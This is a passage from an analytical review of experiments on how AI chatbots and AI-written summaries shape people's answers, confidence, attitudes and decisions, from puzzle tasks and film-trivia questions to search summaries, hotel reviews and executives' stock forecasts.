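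The 79.8 percent overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because some of those who "followed" its wrong advice would have given the same answer unaided. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

The experiment also cannot show how much anybody thought. Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments and looked at cases in which people had opened the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2 percent of these cases, people gave the chatbot's answer, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In 19.7 percent, people rejected it and answered correctly, which they classed as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Under this rule, someone who checks the chatbot's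 justification carefully and finds it convincing is classed as surrendering, just like someone who pastes in the answer without reading it.

People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone, a standardised difference of about 0.5. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was about 51 percent, between 5 and 6 points higher than that of people working alone. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher. People who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident, which suggests that they did not notice how unreliable this chatbot was.

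A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The table compares the accuracy of people who used the chatbot at least twice with everyone's accuracy on one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9 | 32.6 |
| Regular users, chatbot right | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4 | 12.1 |

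Like the people in the right-hand column, an official with a meeting in an hour has the most to gain from a correct answer but is the least likely to notice an error.

In the last experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Few decision-makers get feedback this quickly. A county, for example, learns whether its sea wall was a good idea years after reading the briefing.

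People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, since the experiments did not randomly assign how much people trusted AI.

### Giving up "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments recorded whether people were right or wrong, but an official can often reasonably say that she cannot answer yet. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects this choice.

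The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details, so a model trained mostly on text tends to invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, and the researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as declining.

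In one experiment with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult a language model declined 6 percent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using recorded wrong answers instead. This time, people declined 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with the recorded answers.

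There was no penalty for guessing in those experiments. The next three had 2,508 participants in total, some of whom gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows percentages of all questions.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
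| AI on request | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| AI on request, with payment reminders | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| AI answer always shown | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Under this payment rule, declining a question costs nothing, so answering makes sense only when a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the first pair of paid groups, people without AI answered 33 percent of the questions correctly and 46 percent wrongly, so they lost about 1.3 cents per question. People with AI answered 17 percent correctly and 81 percent wrongly, and lost about 6.4 cents per question.

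Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction was not supported, because where payment increased the share of declined answers, the increase was similar with and without AI. Access to AI still eliminated most declined answers. Paid participants consulted the model less often when they had the choice, and they gave more correct answers than unpaid participants with the same access. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it. A loss of 10 cents is a weak test of how people behave when their reputation or a budget is at stake.

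People also gave the model's wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it. With no payment, people without AI were right on 27.5 percent of questions across the three experiments, and people with AI were right on 9.2 percent. Those with AI did attempt more questions, however. Older research on advice finds that people usually give it too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

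In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and were right 28 percent of the time, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy overall. Unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 on average but were right 10 percent of the time.

The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for feeling that they know enough to respond. They also suggest that people may simply trust AI, or that having any answer at hand may make committing to one feel easier. None of the experiments compared smooth answers with clumsy ones, and the model was instructed to answer briefly, so participants saw little prose that could have impressed them. The experiments show that having an answer available nearly eliminates "I don't know" responses, but fluency is only one possible reason.

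People declined just as rarely when the answer appeared automatically, like a search engine summary, as when they had requested it.

### Does plausibility replace checking?

Two of the three researchers behind the film experiments had already named the wider concern Epistemia. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defines it as a condition in which the plausibility of language takes the place of evaluating evidence, resulting in "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

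Their argument begins with the change from searching for documents to generating answers. A search engine returns a list of documents, and the reader has to open several, compare them and decide which to believe. A language model merges the sources into one answer. The reader no longer sees that the sources disagree, so she loses the cue that might have made her check.

They also argue that the model cannot do the checking for her. It draws one text fragment after another, which they compare to a walk through a network of words that ends when the text is complete, whether or not an inquiry has reached a conclusion. In their view, nothing in this procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. Larger models estimate the probabilities better and write more smoothly, and connecting them to documents, they say, makes them "more convincing rather than more knowing".

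The claim about readers is more persuasive than the claim about models. Developers reward models for correct results in mathematics and programming, so truth influences the probabilities in those fields, even if each fragment is still sampled. A source can also be reliable without understanding anything, as a barometer is. A model that searches documents can give the reader links to check, which a model answering from memory cannot do reliably.

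The claim about readers does not depend on what models understand, but researchers have tested only parts of it. The film experiments show that people commit to answers they would otherwise have withheld, but the researchers did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere, so we don't know whether people stopped checking. Pew found that Google users clicked on results less often when they saw an AI summary, which is consistent with less checking but does not establish it. A direct test would give people the same answer in smooth and in clumsy prose, vary whether it is correct, and count how often they open the sources.

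### The case for relying on the model

Many people who follow a chatbot's advice are behaving sensibly. Nobody can check everything, and a person who relies on a usually accurate source without verifying each answer saves time but will occasionally be wrong. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions on which it was not.

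Critics can object that selecting questions the model would fail decides the result in advance. If a driver's satellite navigation has been right on hundreds of trips and an experimenter secretly reprograms it to send her into a field, her wrong turn reveals little about whether she should use it. Participants in the film experiments were in much the same position, because they had no obvious way of knowing how the questions had been selected. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest, so people used to better chatbots had some reason to expect a correct answer. Participants' average confidence of 75.9 would have been about right for a source that is correct three times in four. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

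The figures from the puzzle experiment allow a rough estimate of how people would do with more reliable advice. If the model is right with probability p, the expected accuracy of the group with access to the chatbot is

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

When the model is right 95 percent of the time, the group is right 69 percent of the time. When the model's accuracy is 70 percent, the group's is 59 percent. The group does better than people working alone as long as the model is right more than about 36 percent of the time. The table also includes a user who always adopts the model's answer and one who always opens the chatbot, then follows right and wrong advice as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did. The second user's accuracy is a range because it depends on how often she finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

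| Expected accuracy (percent) | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 95 | 70 |
| Always opens the chatbot, follows it as participants did | 88–89 | 65–71 |
| Has access, opens it for about half the puzzles | 69 | 59 |
| Works alone | 46 | 46 |

With the better model, a person who uses her own judgement does worse than one who accepts every answer, because she rejects 7.3 percent of the many correct answers and only 20.2 percent of the very few wrong ones. With the weaker model, her judgement makes little difference. This estimate assumes that people would be no more likely to follow a reliable model than one that was wrong about half the time, which is unlikely. It also applies only to puzzles that most people get wrong.

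Other experiments also find that people reject good advice. Researchers call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 percent of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent, so they relied on the AI appropriately in about 64 percent. If they had always followed it, that figure would have been 75 percent. Explanations and more detailed advice made people follow the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

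In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. They missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities to adopt correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. These percentages have different bases, so they don't show which error hurt the teams more. Both errors were much more common when there was agreement on a wrong answer. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt available correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. When the AIs agreed with one another on a wrong answer, they misled initially correct teams more than 10 percent of the time. An official who tells a chatbot her opinion before asking for its view may get confirmation of a wrong answer, and one who consults several similar models may find that they agree on a wrong answer.

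Whether to follow a model also depends on how good one's own judgement is. Suppose an official gets 80 percent of a certain type of yes-or-no question right, her errors are unrelated to the model's, and the two disagree. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that it is right in this case is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83 percent

If the model is right 70 percent of the time, the chance is only 37 percent, and she should keep her own answer. So she needs to know roughly how accurate her model is. The participants who stayed confident through a run of wrong answers show how hard that is to learn from the answers alone. For briefings, 95 percent may be too high an estimate, because the research agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tested often seemed to overstate their sources.

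The calculation also works only for questions that have a right answer. An official could follow a model that is 100 percent accurate by this measure and still make the wrong decision because the model left something out.

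## How far AI summaries move attitudes and choices

Researchers who study AI summaries usually measure how far readers' opinions or choices move towards the summary's slant, because most decisions, unlike puzzles and quiz questions, have no answer key to show whether people adopted a wrong answer. Reported effects range from barely detectable to very large, partly because researchers measured quite different things.

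### Search pages with a one-sided summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on search summaries, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. A control group of 396 saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results after being instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

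The summaries added no facts to the page, so the experiment is close to a pure test of emphasis framing. One summary of the raw milk results listed better digestion, fewer childhood allergies, a stronger immune system and more nutrients, but mentioned no risks.

Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales such as "bad" to "good". They also said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported a policy on it, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table shows how far each type of summary moved people compared with the control group, as a standardised difference (d). Positive numbers are shifts in favour of the product or practice.

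| Outcome | Benefit-framed summary | Harm-framed summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Policy view | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The summaries had small effects, moving attitudes by about 0.4 points in either direction on the six-point scale. But two people who read opposite summaries of the same results would differ by almost 0.8 points on average (d ≈ 0.5).

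The benefit-framed and harm-framed effects did not differ significantly in strength on any of the three outcomes. The experiment therefore does not establish that harm framing changes people's intentions while benefit framing changes only their opinions, though the table may seem to show this. The 95 percent confidence interval for the benefit-framed effect on intentions runs from about zero to 0.2, so that effect could be nearly as large as the harm-framed one.

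A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, although the difference was clear only for summaries that emphasised harms (d = 0.17). If the overall effects are averages of the two positions, a summary at the top moved attitudes by about 0.30 when it emphasised benefits and 0.35 when it emphasised harms. Search engines usually put their summaries at the top, so these higher figures are probably more relevant to real searches. Position did not significantly affect intentions or policy views.

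Benefit-framed summaries had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, so reading a summary could have changed how familiar the topic felt. Still, the result is a reason for concern about briefings on unfamiliar subjects. People who trusted AI more were also easier to influence on several outcomes. Participants rated harm-framed summaries as more useful than benefit-framed ones, but did not trust them more.

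A small average shift in attitude matters most when opinion is closely divided. Suppose people support a proposal once their attitude passes some threshold, and attitudes follow a bell curve. If 50 percent would support it without a summary, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations raises support to 60 percent. If only 10 percent would, the same shift raises support to 15 percent. The actual increases may be smaller, because the weaker results for intentions suggest that a change in attitude may not carry over fully into the choice.

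The experiment tested deliberately one-sided summaries, which are not necessarily what people get from a search engine. Participants hadn't chosen the question and couldn't click on the results. They answered immediately after reading, so the effect might have faded by the next day. In real use, the effect could be larger, because people might ask a leading question, read only the summary and see similar ones for weeks.

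### How often summaries change the tone

The influence of ordinary summaries also depends on how often they are slanted. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured this in summaries of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. The models had no instruction to favour one side.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

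φ = (1/n) Σ I(cᵢ ≠ sᵢ)

Here n is the number of summaries, cᵢ is the label of source i, and sᵢ is the label of its summary. I(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

A second measure shows whether a summary favours the beginning of its source. The researchers split each source into three equal parts and used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated how similar the summary was to the first part (bᵢ) and the middle part (mᵢ). The primacy rate is

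ψ = (1/n) Σ I(bᵢ > mᵢ + 0.05)

A summary with a similarity of 0.92 to the opening and 0.86 to the middle counts towards this rate, while one with 0.90 and 0.87 does not. The formula does not use the last third. The researchers chose the 0.05 threshold as a rule of thumb.

Averaged over all models and both kinds of text, 26.42 percent of summaries changed the tone of the original text and 10.12 percent favoured its opening. The percentages in the table come from the first version of the paper and the replies to its peer reviewers.

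| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Opening favoured, reviews | Opening favoured, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0 | 24.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 22.1 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5 | 21.9 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5 | 26.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8 | 45.9 | 19.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5 | 41.9 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Qwen3 and Gemma, the newest models in the table, had the highest rates on most measures, so the problem does not seem limited to the oldest models. But all six models are now dated, and most are small.

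Some of the changes in tone may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 percent of texts at random, about 15 percent of summaries would appear to change the tone even if none did, which is about the rate that three of the models had for reviews. The true error is probably smaller, because a review that is hard to label often has a summary that is hard to label in the same way, and because star ratings do not always match what people write. Even so, the rates are more useful for comparing models than for counting misleading summaries exactly.

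The primacy results are some evidence that models neglect the later chapters of a long document. But writers often put their main points first, in which case a good summary should resemble the opening. Alessa and colleagues argued that every part of an interview is equally valid. The editor handling the peer review disagreed, saying that summarising an interview would then be pointless.

### Did the summaries add praise?

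A positive slant in review summaries could sell more products, but the four models tested in the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* did not consistently add one. The most common change in slant was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 21.2 percent of Phi-3's summaries and 6.2 to 7.4 percent of the other three models' summaries.

Models also made negative reviews sound neutral, which partly offsets their weakening of praise. Counting all changes, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Llama models made an average of 7.3 percent of summaries more favourable and 7.8 percent less favourable. Only Phi-3 leaned clearly towards the negative, making 23.8 percent less favourable and 10.7 percent more favourable.

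The paper's final version has higher average rates than the first because it adds Qwen3 and Gemma. Averaging the rates in the table reproduces the published 26.42 and 10.12 percent, so the results for the original four models evidently did not change. The finding about dulled praise therefore still holds for those four, although Qwen3 and Gemma could differ.

### The "32 percent" headline

The final version also includes an experiment on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

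The university and the paper both describe this as people being "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, but 84 percent is 62 percent more than 52 percent, so "32% more likely" understates the relative effect.

The 32-point increase in purchases greatly overstates how much a typical summary would matter. The researchers picked extreme examples, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. By the first version's counts, this happened in only about 4 percent of each model's review summaries. If those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average increase over all summaries would be about 1.3 points. But the other summaries do have some influence, and those that dulled praise would probably reduce sales.

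The statistical test may also make the result look more certain than it is. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78. For a difference of this size, that implies about 660 decisions if the two groups were equal in size, or more than nine for each of the 70 participants. A standard chi-squared test treats these decisions as independent, but a person who readily says "yes" to one product may do the same for the next. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

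The experiment shows that people rely on a summary that misrepresents its source, at least when they say what they would buy. Participants spent no money and had little reason to look for the original.

### Hotel reviews

Summaries on commercial websites may lean more clearly towards praise. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews, using VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of words from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

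The gap was larger than 0.23 for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, and reached about 0.45 for low-quality hotels. This could make bad hotels look more like good ones when travellers most need to tell them apart. Quan and Shen suggest that models default to pleasant language when the reviews contain little information.

The hotel study's standardised difference of 1.30 is not comparable to the 0.25 in the search experiment. It is the average gap between texts divided by how much that gap varied between hotels, so it measures how consistently the texts differed. The study had no readers, so it could not measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

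The choice of scoring program also matters. VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a text and converts the total, x, into a score with the formula

x / √(x² + 15)

A text with a total of 4 gets a tone score of 0.72, and one with a total of 10 gets 0.93. A summary can therefore score higher than the average review just because it contains more approving words, even if the guests liked the hotel as much as the summary suggests. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) asked how the result would hold up under other measures of tone. He also objected that one website and one summariser cannot show that AI always amplifies praise. The results for Amazon reviews support this objection.

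A hotel summary also combines about a hundred reviews, while each Amazon summary condensed only one, so the model has more opportunity to leave out a minority of unhappy guests. A company can instruct its summariser to be upbeat, but the study does not show whether TripAdvisor did.

### Rewritten news

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice a slant in AI rewrites of a news article about local emergency managers who were not counting on help from FEMA, the American disaster agency. They mainly used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to rewrite articles in neutral or highly emotional language, with either balanced or one-sided content. In August 2025, 180 people each read one of four rewritten versions, and another 45 read the original.

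Emotional language made readers feel worse and trust the article less. When an emotional article presented both sides, readers found it more biased and more surprising. This fits older research on the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see balanced coverage as biased against them. A slant can therefore backfire when readers notice it, which may be why calm, one-sided prose is a greater concern in a briefing than angry prose.

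The effects of one-sidedness were less clear, and the paper describes them inconsistently. Its abstract emphasises the harm done by emotional language, but its introduction reports that tone had little effect and that framing influenced perceived bias more.

The one-sided versions may not have been very one-sided. The researchers labelled the sentences of each version as for, against or neutral and calculated a measure of variety called entropy:

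H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of sentences with each label. H is 0 if all sentences take the same position and about 1.58 if the three are equally common. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided ones scored 1.30 and 1.22. By this measure, even the one-sided articles contained a considerable mixture.

The study was also too small to reliably detect small effects. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a medium effect (d of about 0.5). With 90 readers in each of two groups, a true effect of 0.25 would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. A weak result here is therefore compatible with the effects Xu and colleagues found in a much larger sample.

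### Chatbots with a political slant and writing suggestions

A conversation gives a model more chances to influence someone than a single summary does. In a 2025 study by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, about 300 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans talked freely with a chatbot that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant. They gave their opinions on little-known political topics in one task and divided a city's budget among public services in the other.

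Opinions and budgets both moved towards the chatbot's slant, even among people who supported the opposite party. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected. The budget task is closer to an official's work than any other experiment described here, because participants had to choose how to spend limited money. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to take a side, and participants would not have had to defend the budget to anyone.

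Models can also influence people while helping them write. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about social issues, some with biased autocomplete suggestions. The suggestions moved users' attitudes towards the position they favoured, and most people did not notice the bias. They also had more influence than similar text that people only read, so seeing the arguments does not fully explain the change.

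One possible reason is that people who accept a suggestion present it as their own. An official who drafts a memo with a chatbot may similarly adopt the memo's position, even if she had none at first. The experiments do not separate this explanation from others, such as the extra attention that writing requires.

### Deliberate persuasion

The effect of AI systems that try to persuade is a rough upper limit on the influence of ordinary summaries. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result suggests that people may not resist persuasion even when their own money is involved.

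The figure "three times as effective" cannot be converted into an effect for summaries, because it is relative and comes without a starting level. A summary also can't answer objections or adapt its arguments as a persuader can, and it usually has no target.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a chatbot promoted sponsored titles, offers a better comparison for choices, since it gives the percentages. To compare them with effects on attitude scales, researchers can turn two percentages into an approximate standardised difference:

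d ≈ (√3/π) × ln(odds ratio)

Reading a summary that reversed the tone of a review had nearly as much effect as a chatbot's sales pitch. People chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time with the chatbot and 22.4 percent of the time with the search engine, an odds ratio of 5.46, or a d of about 0.94. The same calculation gives a d of about 0.87 for the 84 and 52 percent in the product review experiment.

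### Why the sizes differ

The table brings these studies together. An effect marked with ≈ comes from the conversion above.

| Study | People | Model | What varied | Compared with | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | GPT-4o | One-sided summary on a search page | Same page without a summary | Attitude | d = 0.25 and −0.27 |
| Alessa and colleagues | 70 | Older or small models | Summary that made a review positive | Original review | Would buy | 84 vs 52 percent, d ≈ 0.87 |
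| Quan and Shen | None | TripAdvisor's summariser | Nothing; observed 905 hotels | Guest reviews | Tone of text | 0.94 vs 0.71 |
| Khatiwada and colleagues | 225 | GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 | Tone and balance of a news article | Other versions and the original | Emotion, trust, perceived bias | Less trust with emotional tone |
| Fisher and colleagues | About 300 | Chatbot told to take a side | Political slant | Chatbot without added slant | Opinions and budgets | Significant move towards the slant |
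| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Over 2,500 | Writing assistant | Slanted suggestions | Writing without them | Attitude | Move towards the slant |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 | Chatbot told to sell | Promotion of certain books | Search engine | Book chosen | 61.2 vs 22.4 percent, d ≈ 0.94 |

Much of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from what else people could read. Everyone in the search experiment had twelve results that covered both benefits and harms. In the product experiment, people who read a summary did not see the review that contradicted it. Older framing research suggests the same, since Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects when people saw competing frames. An official who reads only a summary likewise won't see anything that contradicts it, although her summary will rarely reverse the meaning of its source.

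Prior opinions also affect how far a summary moves people. Few people have a settled view of a particular headset, so a short text may be all they have to go on. Many Americans already have opinions about fluoride or genetically modified food. The proposed merger of two maternity units probably falls in between, because an official may have firm views on local hospitals but know little about staffing a night shift.

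The researchers also selected their texts differently. Xu and colleagues requested one-sided summaries, while Alessa and colleagues chose the most extreme accidental changes. Neither used a random sample of what people normally read. To estimate the effect of everyday summaries, a researcher would have to test every summary in such a sample on readers, including those that changed nothing.

Finally, attitudes usually move more easily than behaviour. The product experiment seems to contradict this, but its participants only said what they would do. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* reports a more convincing kind of test, an experiment with real purchases. It covered 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website between November 2024 and August 2025. The average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw no review summary. Others saw a balanced or a purely positive one, with a label crediting AI, a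 label crediting a human editor, or no label.

According to Holtz, adding an AI label to a balanced summary increased interest early in the buying process but reduced purchases later. He doubts that this is a general pattern, because an experiment with seven groups allows many comparisons, and some could show differences by chance. Still, the result suggests that an effect on an early step, such as contacting a dealer, may not extend to purchases. Similarly, a briefing may get an option onto the agenda without deciding the vote.

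### Are AI summaries more influential than human ones?

None of these experiments compares an AI summary with a human one of the same slant. Xu and colleagues compared AI summaries with no summary, so a human editor's list of harms might have moved readers just as far. Alessa and colleagues compared AI summaries with the original reviews. When a peer reviewer pointed out the lack of human summaries, they agreed that their study could not show whether AI or human summaries were worse. But they argued that people could never write summaries on the scale at which companies use models, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable.

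That is reasonable for millions of product reviews, but less so for a health official, who could ask a colleague to summarize the proposal. For her, the practical comparison is with a human's summary.

The car-sales experiment comes closest, but it varied only who readers thought had written the summary, not who actually wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also concerns the label. Such experiments can show whether people discount a text because they believe a machine wrote it, but not whether the writing itself has an advantage, such as greater fluency or a more confident tone.

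Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, but persuaders who choose their own arguments differ in what they say as well as how they say it. To test summaries fairly, researchers would give a model and a professional writer the same source, length and list of points to include. Each reader would see one version without knowing who wrote it, and another group would see a balanced version. If the two slanted texts moved readers equally, the effect would come from the selection of facts. If the model's text moved them further, researchers could look for the cause in its wording.

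## What executives, officials and clinicians come to see as viable options

Most participants in the experiments on summaries were judging a product or giving an opinion, and their answers affected no one else. Executives, officials and doctors decide for other people. They usually know the field, have colleagues to consult and may have to defend their choices, all of which could protect them from a slanted answer. But they are also short of time, and if they never learn of an option, the people who depend on them lose it too.

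Researchers have tested doctors fairly thoroughly and executives a little. For officials, there are mostly examples and arguments.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) described an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Each participant looked at a recent share price chart for the AI chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the stock in small groups, without software, and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then gave a revised forecast.

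The two groups started with similar expectations. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of about $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. Çelebi doesn't report the size of these changes in accuracy.

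The researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. Such forecasts became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after discussions. The measure is rough, because someone who copies "$143.62" from a chatbot may be no surer than someone who rounds it to $144.

The shift towards optimism is a firmer finding than the loss of accuracy. The experiment used only one stock, so the accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on what the price happened to do. If Nvidia had risen steeply afterwards, the optimists could have been more accurate with the same reasoning. The experiment also had no third group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from ChatGPT and how much from the colleagues.

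The researchers suggest that ChatGPT encouraged people to expect Nvidia's past rise to continue, that its detailed answers impressed them, and that nobody in the discussions wanted to look naive. They did not test these explanations separately. The version of ChatGPT used in the study had no live market data and is now old.

### What models forecast on their own

Another line of research supports the idea that models expect trends to continue. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank their performance in the following week. They did this for 1,283 contests in which people had done the same task. The model gave the most weight to recent weeks, as the people had. But individual stocks tend to reverse over such short periods, so the model's rankings were negatively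 related to how the stocks then performed.

For 500 randomly chosen cases, the researchers also gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns. They asked it for the next month's expected return, and for low and high figures that should bracket the actual return 80 percent of the time.

| | Percent |
|---|---|
| Average past monthly return | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o's average forecast | 2.0 |
| Average return that followed | 1.12 |
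| Outcomes inside GPT-4o's 80 percent range | 69 |
| Outcomes inside a range taken directly from past returns | 78 |
| Outcomes below GPT-4o's low figure (10 intended) | 11 |
| Outcomes above GPT-4o's high figure (10 intended) | 19 |

A forecast like this can determine which options a manager considers. Suppose a fund looks only at investments with an expected monthly return above 1.5 percent. The typical stock here has a past average below that cutoff, but GPT-4o's forecast puts it above. The forecast's narrow range matters too, because the model was about right on how often large losses occur but mostly missed large gains. A manager who used that range would prepare adequately for bad months but might reject a risky investment with a small chance of a very high return.

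Executives have done much worse than this at judging ranges. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o's forecasts with a survey of chief financial officers, who had also given ranges meant to contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. The executives' ranges contained it only 36 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because they were forecasting the whole market rather than single stocks, but an executive who used the model's range instead of her own might well be more accurate.

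Better instructions did not eliminate the tendency to follow trends. The most effective prompt had GPT-4o reflect on research about investors' mistakes and rewrite its own instructions, which reduced the excess weight on past returns by about 30 percent. In a talk summarised by Princeton (2026), Green pointed out that models show such biases even though they have demonstrably learned the research on them. Consulting a second model might not have helped either. In a similar test on the American stock market as a whole, forecasts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which like GPT-4o are now old models, correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67.

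Models are not always too optimistic. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 role-play real chief financial officers and predict how each had answered a survey question about their optimism for the American economy. Across 6,075 responses, the model's predictions averaged 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the executives' own answers averaged 60.1. The model was predicting other people's opinions rather than giving its own advice, so this result does not contradict the stock forecasts, but it is evidence against a consistent bias towards good news.

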